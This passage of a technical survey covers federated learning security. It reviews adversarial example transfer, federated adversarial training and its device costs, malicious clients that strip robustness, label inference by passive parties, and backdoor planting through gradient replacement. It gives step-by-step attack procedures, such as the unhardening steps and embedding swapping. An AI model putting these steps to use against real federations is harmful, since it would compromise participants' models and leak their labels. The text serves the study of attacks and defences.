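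Every client then attacked every other client with ten steps of projected gradient descent. Accuracy under attack is the share of perturbed inputs that the victim's model still classified correctly, so a low figure means that the attack transferred. With a shared model, it was 0% on CIFAR-10, on celebrity photographs and on news articles to be classified as real or fake. With FedEM, it was 13%, 13% and 26% respectively.

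On CIFAR-10, the models of clients that trained alone were hard to fool, with 33% accuracy on adversarial examples, but their ordinary accuracy was only 38%, compared with 93% for the shared model. FedEM came between the two, with an ordinary accuracy of 76%.

FedEM personalises each client's model by combining component models. The server sends these components to all clients, so an attacker lacks only the proportions in which the victim combines them. Kim and colleagues found that the attack on FedEM became more successful when clients with different data colluded and averaged their perturbations.

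An attacker who cannot extract any model can still use its training data to make adversarial examples. Li and colleagues had malicious clients train honestly, then pool their data to build a substitute model. They measured the transfer rate, which is the percentage of perturbations fooling the substitute that also fool the target, counting only inputs that both models classify correctly before the attack. In a federation of 100 clients with evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, one client's data gave a transfer rate of about 3%. Pretraining the substitute on other images and augmenting the data raised this to 36%, and data from seven to ten clients gave more than 80%. In a federation of ten, a single malicious client's data gave more than 60%.

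Transfer became harder when the server averaged more clients per round and when the clients' data differed more. Attackers could partly offset this by training the substitute in a simulated federation, which made it resemble the target more closely.

### Federated adversarial training

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, extended adversarial training, the usual defence against such attacks, to federated learning. The clients jointly look for weights that solve

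$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum chooses weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation. In each round:

1. A client uses its current model to compute perturbations for some of its training examples.
2. It trains on a mixture of perturbed and ordinary examples, all with their correct labels.
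3. It sends its update, and the server averages the updates as usual.

Zizzo and colleagues first tried this with 51 clients that held equal shares of the data and took part in every round. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 35.6%, compared with 38.6% for adversarial training on pooled data. The gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST, where the accuracies were 69.4% and 80.4%.

A more realistic test used handwritten characters from 3,500 writers, with three clients per round. Training failed to converge when half or all of the examples were adversarial. It converged when clients began with 10% adversarial examples and switched to 80% after 200 rounds. Accuracy under attack reached 33.7%, but ordinary accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 82.6% without adversarial training. Zizzo and colleagues found this schedule by trial and error, and an operator who cannot see the clients' data may be unable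 to do the same.

Kim and colleagues added adversarial training to each of their three methods. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10. The external attacker did not take part in the federation and used a separately trained model.

| How clients train | Ordinary accuracy: without → with adversarial training | Accuracy under internal attack | Accuracy under external attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 93% → 80% | 0% → 30% | 2% → 77% |
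| Each client alone | 38% → 30% | 33% → 28% | 38% → 28% |
| Personalised (FedEM) | 76% → 66% | 13% → 48% | 21% → 62% |

Adversarial training of the shared model stopped most external attacks but far fewer internal ones, because an internal attacker computes its perturbations on the hardened model itself. On the news articles, accuracy under internal attack stayed at 0%.

Kim and colleagues combined FedEM with adversarial training in a method they call pFedDef. Under internal attack, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 30% for federated adversarial training. The paper reports this gain of 18 percentage points as a relative improvement of 60%. A survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describes it as a 60% gain over "standard approaches", but the baseline was federated adversarial training, not an undefended model.

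On CIFAR-10, the gain came with a loss of 14 points of ordinary accuracy and 15 points of accuracy under external attack. The tradeoff was better on the celebrity photographs, where accuracy under internal attack rose from 18% to 35% and ordinary accuracy stayed at 78%. In a simpler method, clients trained the hardened shared model further on their own data. They eventually became about as robust as with pFedDef, but lost ordinary accuracy as they overfitted.

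Adversarial training seems to help FedEM partly by making the clients' models less alike. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between two clients' decision boundaries along an adversarial perturbation, and the average rose from 4.5 to 32.7. Colluding clients that averaged their perturbations had much less success against pFedDef than against FedEM. An attacker could also search for a single perturbation that fools all three component models, which would be a harder test than averaging separate perturbations.

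### The cost on small devices

Adversarial training does not make a client send more data, but it requires much more computation. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022) describes a set-up that perturbs half of each batch in seven steps. This adds the work of $0.5\times 7=3.5$ ordinary training steps to each one, so a client does about 4.5 times the usual computation.

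*SAFE* (2026), a method for brain-computer interfaces, reduces this computation by using the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step. If a client perturbed half of each batch, it would do about 1.5 times the usual computation. But the attacker can take more steps than the defender trained against, and multi-step attacks are generally stronger.

Memory is also an obstacle, because a phone that cannot hold a large model has to move weights and intermediate results to and from storage. *FedProphet* (2024) reports that these transfers can take up most of the training time. Adversarial training requires additional passes through the model, and each pass adds more transfers. Some earlier methods saved memory by having weak devices train smaller models, but this lowered accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial inputs. *FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divided the model into modules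 and had each device train only one of them per round.

A newer approach starts from a large pretrained model and trains only a small addition to it. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses LoRA-FA, which freezes the original weights and represents the change to each layer as a product of two thin matrices, only one of which the client trains. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 with ViT-L, a large image transformer, this reduced the number of trained weights from 292 million to 1.15 million and memory use from 11.4 to 3.3 gigabytes. Accuracy under attack was 63.0%, slightly higher than the 62.2% from training all the weights. With the much smaller ResNet-18, however, LoRA-FA lowered accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 46.7%.

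The savings in time were smaller. An epoch with ViT-L took 4,390 seconds, down from 6,380, because the computation must still pass through the whole network. Lorica's clients share the LoRA-FA weights but each keeps its own final classification layer, so the method also personalises the model. pFedDef instead compensates for weak devices by having clients with spare capacity generate more adversarial examples.

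### A theorem on transfer between clients

If personalisation protects clients by making their models differ, an attacker should succeed most often against clients whose data resembles its own. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) try to prove this in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*. Their attacker is a current or former client that knows the task, its own data and its own local model, but not the victim's. The federation uses FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that adds a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w-w^t\|^2$ to keep each local model $w$ close to the current global model $w^t$.

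They measure transfer by comparing the loss of the attacker's model, $\ell_A$, and of the victim's, $\ell_V$, on the same adversarial example. A small gap means that an example which causes a high loss for the attacker's model also does so for the victim's. Let $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ be the shares of class $c$ in the two clients' data. The printed theorem is

$$|\ell_A-\ell_V|\ \le\ \iota\eta\,\Big\|\sum_{c} \big(p_V(c)-p_A(c)\big)\Big\| + \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^l\,G_{\max}^{(m-1-l)}$$

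where $\iota$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is the number of local training steps, and $G_{\max}^{(j)}$ is the largest gradient of the attacker's model at step $j$. The factor $b$ describes how an existing difference between the models can grow in one step.

In this form, the theorem does not connect transfer to the clients' data. Each client's class shares add up to 1, so the signed differences between the two clients' shares always add up to 0. If 10% of the attacker's messages and 50% of the victim's are spam, the differences are 0.4 for spam and −0.4 for other messages. Only the second sum remains, and it does not involve these differences.

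The proof and the experiments indicate what the formula should be. The last step of the proof multiplies the two sums instead of adding them, and the experiments measure the distance between clients with absolute differences, which would be 0.8 in the spam example. With both corrections, the bound becomes

$$|\ell_A-\ell_V|\ \le\ \iota\eta\,\sum_{c}\big|p_V(c)-p_A(c)\big|\ \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^l\,G_{\max}^{(m-1-l)}$$

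In the corrected proof, both clients begin the round with the same global model, so the distance between their weights starts at 0. At each local step, the gradient is an average over classes, weighted by the client's class shares. The difference in shares therefore adds at most $\eta\, G_{\max}\sum_c|p_V(c)-p_A(c)|$ to the distance, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest gradient for any class. Each step also multiplies the existing distance by at most $b$. Adding up the steps bounds the distance between the weights, and multiplying that bound by $\iota$ bounds the gap in loss.

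This argument assumes that examples of a given class produce the same average gradient for both clients. It covers clients with different proportions of spam, but not clients who receive different kinds of spam. If two clients had identical class shares, the bound would be 0, so their models would be identical after local training. This is not true of real clients, whose finite datasets differ.

Even the corrected theorem does not guarantee that the victim's model makes a mistake. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With ten classes, a mistake is certain only if that probability is below 10%, which means a loss above $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. Suppose the attacker's model gives the correct class a probability of 2%, for a loss of 3.9. If the two models' losses differ by at most 1, the victim's loss is at least 2.9 and its model must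 be wrong. If they could differ by 2, the victim's model might give the correct class a probability of 15%, which could still be the highest of the ten.

The theorem also doesn't show that different data protects a client, because an upper bound on the gap can be large when the gap is small. The bound grows quickly with local training, too. Since the victim's class shares add up to 1, $b$ equals $1-\eta\mu+\eta\gamma$, where $\gamma$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights. So $b$ exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma>\mu$. If $b$ were 1.1, the sum over 100 local steps could reach about 138,000 times the largest gradient.

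Li and colleagues proved a theorem about transfer in federated learning in 2023. It concerns the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients, which determines how well a perturbation of limited length transfers. For the two spam filters above, the cosine is 0.62, so the attacker's perturbation moves the victim's score 62% as far as one computed on the victim's own filter would. The theorem predates the work of Xiong and colleagues, who believe theirs is the first theoretical analysis of transfer in federated learning. Their analysis does go beyond the work of Kim and colleagues, who measured transfer but called its theory an open problem.

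Li and colleagues derive a lower bound on the expected cosine, and this bound weakens as the clients' data diverges. Xiong and colleagues add a bound for a particular attacker and victim that depends on their class shares. A weaker lower bound does not prove that transfer declines, so neither theorem shows that differences in data make clients safer.

### How much do differences in data protect clients?

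Xiong and colleagues tested their prediction on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, in federations of 10 or 100 clients. The gap in loss increased with the distance between the clients' class shares. The rank correlation between the two (1 is a perfect match in ranking) was above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other.

This pattern offered little practical protection. Without a defence, accuracy under attack was below 1% in every test, whether or not the clients' data was similar. FedProx keeps local models close to a shared global model, so they may never differ enough to stop an attack. FedEM kept somewhat more accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiments, which used different attacks and networks.

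Xiong and colleagues propose a defence that combines federated adversarial training with an input filter. The filter uses a singular value decomposition, which expresses an image as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. The client learns a mask that rescales these strengths, ideally suppressing the patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit, and then reconstructs the image. The table gives results for unevenly divided data and one of the four attacks they used. VGG11 and WRN28 are image classifiers, and WRN28 is the larger.

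| Dataset and network | Ordinary accuracy: adversarial training → with filter added | Accuracy under attack: adversarial training → with filter added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 86.1% → 83.6% | 47.5% → 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN28 | 74.5% → 77.5% | 47.5% → 56.7% |
| SVHN, VGG11 | 93.6% → 94.1% | 27.6% → 29.0% |
| SVHN, WRN28 | 90.8% → 92.0% | 23.5% → 25.2% |

The filter helped noticeably on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on SVHN, where the defended models still misclassified more than 70% of the attacked images. Xiong and colleagues did not compare their defence with pFedDef, although they cite it, so it is unclear which works better.

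With evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, their results were much higher, at 80% or more under the same attack. Zizzo and colleagues, whose attacker used the defended model itself, got only 35.6% with the same limit on the perturbation. The networks also differ, but the contrast suggests that a client could do more damage by keeping a copy of the defended global model than by relying on its own local model.

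### How malicious clients can undermine the defence

Qi and colleagues point out that most methods of federated adversarial training assume that all clients are honest. A malicious client can exploit this assumption to sabotage the training. Some attacks aim to make the model worse at everything. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers* (Wang, Sahay and colleagues, 2023) describes clients that add adversarial perturbations to their own training data to lower the accuracy of a radio-signal classifier. Routine tests may reveal such an attack, but one that lowers only the model's robustness is harder to notice.

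Zizzo and colleagues showed that clients can make a model look robust when it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. The attackers trained the model to give extremely confident outputs, which makes the gradient with respect to the input almost vanish. Projected gradient descent relies on this gradient, so an evaluator who uses it finds few adversarial examples, although many exist. To get past Krum, a filter that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, the attackers changed a single layer.

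On MNIST, the resulting model appeared to classify 82.0% of adversarial examples correctly, but this fell to 0.3% when the evaluator scaled the outputs back before computing the gradient. The attack required 24 malicious clients out of 51, the most that Krum is designed to tolerate, and it did not work against trimmed means. A different attack, which placed updates just inside the normal spread of honest ones, lowered a trimmed-mean model's accuracy on adversarial examples from 92.8% to 46.2%, while its ordinary accuracy remained at 94.0%.

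Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, made the removal of robustness the explicit goal. The attackers look for weights that satisfy

$$\max_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_w(x),y)\big]\le H$$

The first part makes the model as easy to fool as possible, and the limit $H$ keeps its loss on ordinary inputs low. Unlike a backdoor, which depends on a particular trigger pattern, this sabotage makes adversarial perturbations in general more effective, so it helps anyone who can compute one.

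The attackers first need a model without robustness, but the server only sends them hardened ones. They can produce one as follows:

1. A few colluding clients take the current global model and train it among themselves.
2. For five rounds, they perturb half of their examples and label each with the wrong answer that the model gives. This makes the model forget its robustness.
3. For another five rounds, they train only on ordinary data to restore ordinary accuracy.
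4. They scale up the difference between this model and the global one and submit it, as in model replacement.

In a first test, a single attacker in a federation of 40 used a ready-made model that had not been adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 42.7% to 0.4%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, so an operator who checked only that figure would have seen an improvement. The procedure above also produced models with little robustness, but when only a few clients colluded, the models overfitted to those clients' data and had lower ordinary accuracy.

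A trimmed mean stopped the single large update and kept accuracy under attack at 42.3%. The attackers then sent smaller updates over 20 rounds. With five attackers and a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest 5% of values, accuracy under attack fell to 1.1%. It was 12.0% when the trimmed mean dropped 10% at each end, but the attackers also used smaller updates in that test.

These settings favoured the attackers, who always outnumbered the values that the server dropped at each end. With 40 clients and five attackers, the server dropped two values (5%) or four (10%) at each end. The paper also tested ten attackers against a server that dropped four or eight. The results therefore do not show whether the attack would defeat a trimmed mean that drops at least as many values at each end as there are attackers.

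Taking the median of the clients' values for each weight worked better, and generally failed only when attackers were in the majority. Kim and colleagues still prefer the trimmed mean because they consider it better for privacy. This is doubtful, because the server must compare individual clients' values to compute either one, and ordinary secure aggregation prevents that. They also propose using the median only for the five of the network's 21 layers where hardened and ordinary models differ most. Against the five attackers, this raised accuracy under attack from 1.1% to 7.8% in one setting and from 12.0% to 22.5% in the other, but accuracy remained well below its level before the attack.

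Robust averaging can also weaken adversarial training when every client is honest. When only 15 of the 40 clients could generate adversarial examples, accuracy under attack was 14% lower with a trimmed mean and 20% lower with a median than when all 40 did, although the total number of examples was about the same. The server probably discarded much of what the 15 clients had learned, as it does with other honest clients whose updates are unusual.

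## Label inference: how a party without labels finds the target class

A client in a horizontal system can add a trigger to records and relabel them, but a passive party has no labels to change. When the passive party alters a record's features or embedding, the active party still pairs that record with its true label. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) conclude in *VILLAIN* that the attacker must add the trigger only to records that already belong to the target class.

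Suppose the wearable maker wants its trigger to produce the answer "low risk", and 60% of the insurer's past customers were low risk. If it adds the trigger to the records of randomly chosen customers, about 60% of them will be low risk, the same as among everyone else, so the trigger gives the model no information about the label. If it adds the trigger only to the records of low-risk customers, the trigger always appears with the label "low risk", and the model can learn to link the two.

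Most vertical backdoors begin with label inference. Of the eleven attacks and variants that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, eight infer labels from gradients or embeddings, and the other three assume that the attacker already knows enough records of the target class.

### How a gradient reveals a label

A classifier gives each record a score $z_c$ for every class $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the true class is $y$, the usual cross-entropy loss is

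$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c$. The term $-z_y$ contributes $-1$, but only for the true class. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c - t_c$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The gradient is simply the prediction minus the label. If the model predicts $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the second class is correct, the gradient is $(0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$. Since every probability lies between 0 and 1, the only negative entry is always that of the true class.

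A passive party sees these numbers if nothing trainable lies between its embedding and the scores. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls such systems aggregate VFL. If each party sends one score per class and the active party adds them up, each party receives exactly the gradient above. It also knows which record each gradient belongs to, because the parties matched their records before training. It can therefore sort the whole training set by class in one pass, with no labelled examples.

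*LEA* (2026) calls this direct label inference and notes that it requires a separate gradient for each record. A gradient summed over a batch would reveal less. For example, if the model gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every record in a batch of 100, the summed gradient's entry for a class with 14 records is $10-14=-4$. The party could work out from this how many records belong to the class, but not which ones.

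### What a trainable top model hides

With a trainable top model, the sign rule no longer works. If the top model is a single linear layer, party $k$ receives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_k} = \sum_c (p_c - t_c)\,w_c$$

where $w_c$ holds the weights that connect its embedding to the score for class $c$. The party does not know these weights. Suppose they are $(1,0)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ for the three classes. The record above then produces the gradient $(1.5, 0.9)$, which has no negative entry.

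The gradient still shows which records share a class. Another record of the second class, with predictions $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, produces the gradient $(0.7, 0.8)$. The cosine of the angle between this gradient and the first is 0.95, so they point in nearly the same direction. A record of the first class with predictions $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ produces $(-0.5, -0.1)$, and its cosine with the first gradient is −0.94.

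Gradients within a class are similar because they all contain the term $-w_y$, but they are not identical, since the remaining terms depend on the model's predictions. As the model becomes confident about a record, the gradient shrinks and its direction depends on the small errors that remain. This fits the observation by Zhao and colleagues that gradients separate the classes only early in training, and embeddings only later.

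After grouping the records, the attacker still needs some prior knowledge to identify which group corresponds to the target class. The methods differ in how much they require.

### Completing the bottom model

In model completion, a passive party that has a few labelled records trains a small classifier on those records' embeddings and uses it to label the rest.

*LADSG* (2025) distinguishes passive label inference, in which the party otherwise follows the protocol, from active label inference. In the active version, the party enlarges its own training steps, for example by raising its learning rate, so that the top model relies more on its embeddings, which then carry more information about the label.

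*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) uses model completion as the first stage of a backdoor attack. The attacker has 40 labelled records for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 100 for Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks. The attacker passes these records through its bottom model, trains a substitute for the top model on the resulting embeddings, and then labels the training records it shares with the other parties.

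The attacker must decide when to stop inferring labels and start planting the backdoor. Early in training the embeddings are poor, so many inferred labels are wrong, but if the attacker waits too long, too few rounds remain for the model to learn the trigger. In runs of 100 rounds, the best time to switch was around round 60 or 70, depending on the dataset. Naseri and colleagues suggest switching when the model reaches about 70% of its final accuracy, although a passive party that never sees the predictions would have to estimate when that happens.

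They also report that the backdoor needs roughly 60% label accuracy, but another of their experiments shows that this cannot be a strict requirement over the whole dataset. When the attacker had labels for only four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, overall label accuracy was 34%, but the backdoor worked almost as well as before. The attacker only has to recognise the target class and the class whose records it wants the model to misclassify. If the 34% counts every record of the six unknown classes as an error, accuracy within the four known classes was about 85%.

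### Comparing gradients with one known record

Bai and colleagues need only one record that the attacker knows to be in the target class. Their method, embedding swapping, tests whether another record belongs to the same class:

1. The attacker sends the record's real embedding and notes the length of the gradient it gets back.
2. The next time the record appears in a batch, the attacker sends the embedding of the known record instead.
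3. If the original gradient was short and the new one is not much longer, the attacker concludes that the record is in the target class.

A wrong or uncertain prediction produces a longer gradient. With two classes and a linear top model, the length is proportional to $1-p_y$. Suppose the insurer's model gives a customer's true label a probability of 90%, and the wearable maker swaps in the embedding of a known low-risk customer. If the original customer is also low-risk, the probability might fall to 85%, which would make the gradient 1.5 times as long. If the original customer is high-risk, the new embedding doesn't match the label, so the probability might fall to 40%, which would make the gradient six times as long.

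Swapping every record's embedding would disturb training, so the attacker trains a classifier to pick the records most likely to belong to the target class. On CIFAR-10, it tests 14 records in each batch of 128. An active party could also notice several records with identical embeddings, so the attacker varies the replacement, drawing it from records it has already assigned to the target class, and can add a little noise.

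With two parties, 90% to 96% of the records that the attacker assigned to the target class belonged to it, depending on the dataset. For model completion, the range was 67% to 92% in its passive form and 72% to 94% in its active form. These figures do not measure how many target records the attacker missed, but that matters less for a backdoor because poisoning 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set takes only 500 records, and each class has 5,000.

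The method worked less well when more parties split the features. On CIFAR-10, label accuracy fell from 96% with two parties to 65% with sixteen. A party with a sixteenth of the input has less effect on the prediction, so swapping its embedding changes the gradient less.

*Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also starts from one known record, but compares the direction of gradients instead of their length. Its attack is also called BadVFL but is unrelated to the one by Naseri and colleagues. In each batch, the attacker replaces its features for five randomly chosen records with those of the known record. Its own part of the input is then the same for all of them, which removes one source of difference between the gradients. The attacker assigns a record to the target class if the cosine similarity between that record's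 gradient and the known record's gradient exceeds 0.6.

Xuan and colleagues justify this with a linear top model, but their formula leaves out the predictions and so gives every record of a class the same gradient. The full formula above implies only that gradients within a class are similar. Xuan and colleagues report how many records of each class the attacker selected, but not an overall accuracy. Most selections were correct, though the attacker mistook some dogs for cats.

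The two methods respond differently to a deeper top model. Xuan and colleagues found that their attack weakened on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as they added hidden layers, which they attribute to errors in finding the target class. Bai and colleagues found that label accuracy stayed above 87% on all six datasets with top models of three to seven layers. A gradient's direction depends on every layer it passes through, but a contradictory embedding should raise the loss at any depth.

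### Clustering embeddings, and what the clusters mean

An attacker can also group the embeddings. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) describes an attack that computes the average embedding of each class from a few labelled records, then uses these averages to assign the remaining records to classes. *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024) surveys related methods, including one that looks for clusters without knowing the number of classes. An attacker without labelled records can sometimes work out which class each cluster represents from its size. If a disease is rare, for example, the smaller cluster probably contains the patients who have it.

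Clustering and model completion both assume that training makes embeddings reflect the labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, dispute this. They argue that the bottom model mostly extracts features, and that its embeddings cluster by class only because records of the same class already have similar features. When they reassigned the labels so that classes no longer matched these natural similarities, existing attacks became much less accurate, and some failed entirely.

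Successful clustering on image datasets is weak evidence that the attack will work on other data. Pictures of cats resemble one another whatever the model is learning, but an insurer's high-risk customers may include both active and inactive people. A wearable maker that clusters its embeddings might only separate active people from inactive ones, without finding the high-risk class. The sign rule does not have this weakness because it infers the label directly from the gradient.

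Liu, Xu and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that each successive layer contains at least as much information about the label as the one before. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem is misleading for true labels, because a layer that only transforms its input cannot add information about the label. Within a bottom model, the amount can only stay the same or fall. The increases they measured there probably mean that the label becomes easier to extract in later layers. In the top model, some of the increase may also come from combining several parties' features. The experiment with reassigned labels does not depend on the theorem.

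### What if the party does not know the task?

Zhao and colleagues object that a passive party would not know the task. The objection applies even if the attacker needs only one labelled record, because the attacker must still know what the classes are and which one the record belongs to. Their threat model allows no such knowledge, and under it they conclude that no existing attack is feasible.

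Naseri and colleagues consider a small labelled set easy to collect. That is plausible for photographs, which anyone can label by looking, but not for an insurer's risk ratings. A single labelled record would be easier to get. For instance, an employee of the wearable maker who has a policy with the insurer might know how the insurer classified them. The attacker would still have to know that this person was in the training set and that the classification matched the training label.

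Zhao and colleagues suggest, but do not demonstrate, how an attacker could do without this knowledge. The attacker would cluster the training records and give each cluster a provisional label and its own trigger. Once the model was in use, it would send embeddings with each trigger and observe the results to learn which class each cluster represents. This requires the attacker to observe some consequence of the predictions, which the active party may keep to itself. The clusters must also match the insurer's classes, which the experiment with reassigned labels gives reason to doubt.

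### Protecting the labels

The active party can make gradients less informative before sending them, either by adding random noise or by compressing each gradient, which means keeping only the largest entries and setting the rest to zero. Bai and colleagues tested both defences against embedding swapping. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, where main-task accuracy without a defence was about 77%. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise.

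| Defence | Setting | Label accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | $\varepsilon=10$ | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| Noise | $\varepsilon=1$ | 68.4% | 53.8% |
| Noise | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 20.9% | 26.5% |
| Compression | keep 50% | 86.7% | 66.4% |
| Compression | keep 15% | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Noise and compression | keep 80% | 90.9% | 69.1% |
| Noise and compression | keep 50% | 64.7% | 53.9% |

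Every defense setting that stopped label inference also ruined the model. Moderate compression does little because it keeps the largest gradient entries, which carry most of the information about the label. The trade-off was somewhat better on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, where keeping 50% of the noisy gradient reduced label-inference accuracy from 93% to 53% and main-task accuracy from 70% to 61%.

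Noise worked better against Xuan and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, where a suitable amount largely stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, however, stopping the backdoor lowered accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points. An operator would have to find the right amount of noise for each task without knowing which attack to expect.

Other defences change the labels. One version of label differential privacy flips some labels at random before training. The survey by Liu, Lou and colleagues cites research showing that label inference can remain accurate even under a strong label differential privacy guarantee. One reason is that a party may be able to predict many labels from its features, whatever happens to any single label in training.

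Label disguise replaces each label with a softer, fake one and trains a decoder to recover the real class from the model's output. Suppose the fake label for the second class is $(0.1, 0.45, 0.45)$. With predictions of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the gradient on the scores is $(0.6, -0.25, -0.35)$, which now has two negative entries. The one larger in magnitude corresponds to the third class, which is wrong. But if every record of a class gets the same fake label, their gradients may still resemble one another, so an attacker who knows one record's label could still look for records with similar gradients.

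Liu, Xu and colleagues propose moving layers from the bottom models to the top model, so that the parties send embeddings from an earlier layer. They report that moving one layer gave substantial protection, and that moving three reduced label inference to random guessing while improving the model's predictions. They say the defence has no overhead, but it shifts computation to the active party. Embeddings from an earlier layer may also be closer to the raw features, which could help the active party reconstruct a passive party's data. The defence targets attacks that infer labels from embeddings, and it may do less against embedding swapping, which remained accurate when Bai and colleagues made the top model deeper. However, they added new layers instead of moving existing ones.

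## Planting a backdoor in a vertical system

Suppose the wearable maker knows that one or more of the insurer's past customers belong to the low-risk class. It now wants to plant a trigger that makes the joint model rate any applicant as low risk. Let $P$ be the training records that carry the trigger, $C$ the other records, and $\tau$ the target class. The attacker wants training to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\ell(\hat y_i,y_i)+\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\ell(\hat y_i,\tau)$$

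The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary records, and the second makes it predict the target class when the trigger is present. Since a passive party cannot change labels, it has to pursue this goal through its features, its embeddings and its use of the gradients it receives.

A passive party has one advantage over a client. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020) points out that the passive party contributes to every batch and that no server averages its contribution with those of other participants.

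Most of these attacks require at least one record that the attacker knows to be in the target class. Shen, Huang and colleagues consider even this requirement unrealistic. In *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, they propose an attack that needs no additional information about labels.

### Replacing gradients

If the active party only adds up the parties' class scores, the gradient each party receives is the prediction minus the label. In the earlier example, where the true class is the second, this gradient is $(0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$. An attacker who wants the model to predict the first class subtracts 1 from the first entry and adds 1 to the second, which gives $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. The active party would have sent this gradient if the record's label had been the first class. The attacker then trains its bottom model with the altered gradient.

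Encryption does not prevent this attack. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, consider parties that exchange messages under homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The attacker can add an encrypted 1 to an entry of the gradient, or subtract one from it, without being able to read the gradient, but it still has to know the record's true class to choose the right entry.

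With a trainable top model, the entries of the gradient no longer correspond to classes. Liu, Yi and Chen therefore proposed gradient replacement, which needs only one known record of the target class:

1. The attacker chooses a small set of training records that carry the trigger. They can belong to any class.
2. Whenever the known record appears in a batch, the attacker saves the gradient $g_\tau$ that it receives for that record.
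3. Whenever a triggered record $i$ appears, the attacker discards the gradient for it and adjusts its bottom model with $\gamma\, g_\tau\, \partial e_i/\partial\theta$ instead.

The gradient $g_\tau$ shows how the known record's embedding should change to look more like the target class. The attacker amplifies that change by a factor $\gamma$ and applies it to the triggered record. Setting $\gamma$ to 10 worked well in the experiments. Amplification probably matters because $g_\tau$ shrinks as the model becomes confident about the known record. The saved gradient can also be out of date, because with 60,000 records in batches of 64, a single known record appears about once every 940 steps.

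A trainable top model can undo the attack. It receives the triggered records' unusual embeddings with their true labels, so it can learn that these embeddings belong to the original classes. To prevent this, the attacker submits random vectors for triggered records during training and sends their real embeddings only at prediction time. The top model still learns what ordinary target-class embeddings look like, and the attacker trains its bottom model to produce similar ones when the trigger is present.

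A party that controls its embeddings could also train honestly and then imitate the target class at prediction time, as in the triggerless attack described in *Is the Trigger Essential?*. But if the party trains its bottom model to respond to a trigger, nobody has to manipulate the embedding later. For example, a customer could set off the backdoor by supplying data with the right pattern.

Liu, Yi and Chen tested gradient replacement with two passive parties, one of them malicious, and an active party that held only labels. They used two datasets:

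- On MNIST, the honest party held the upper half of each digit and the attacker the lower half. The trigger was four white pixels in 600 of the 60,000 training images.
- NUS-WIDE contains images with associated text. The honest party held the image features and the attacker held 1,000 text features. The trigger was a text feature that occurs naturally in 152 of the 60,000 training records, 125 of them labelled "animal". The attacker wanted the model to answer "buildings".

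When the active party added up the parties' outputs, the backdoor worked on both MNIST and NUS-WIDE, and main-task accuracy remained high. When it combined the outputs with a trainable layer instead, the backdoor failed on MNIST but still worked on NUS-WIDE. The trainable layer also improved main-task accuracy on MNIST from 95.7% to 97.1%, so the active party had reason to use it regardless of the backdoor threat.

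Liu, Zou and colleagues later reported success rates above 90% in some settings. They split MNIST and CIFAR images in half between two parties and marked 1% of the training images. The attacker knew ten records of the target class. The active party only added up the outputs, so these results do not show that the attack works against a trainable top model. The CIFAR tests had only 20 triggered images, so each one changes the success rate by five percentage points.

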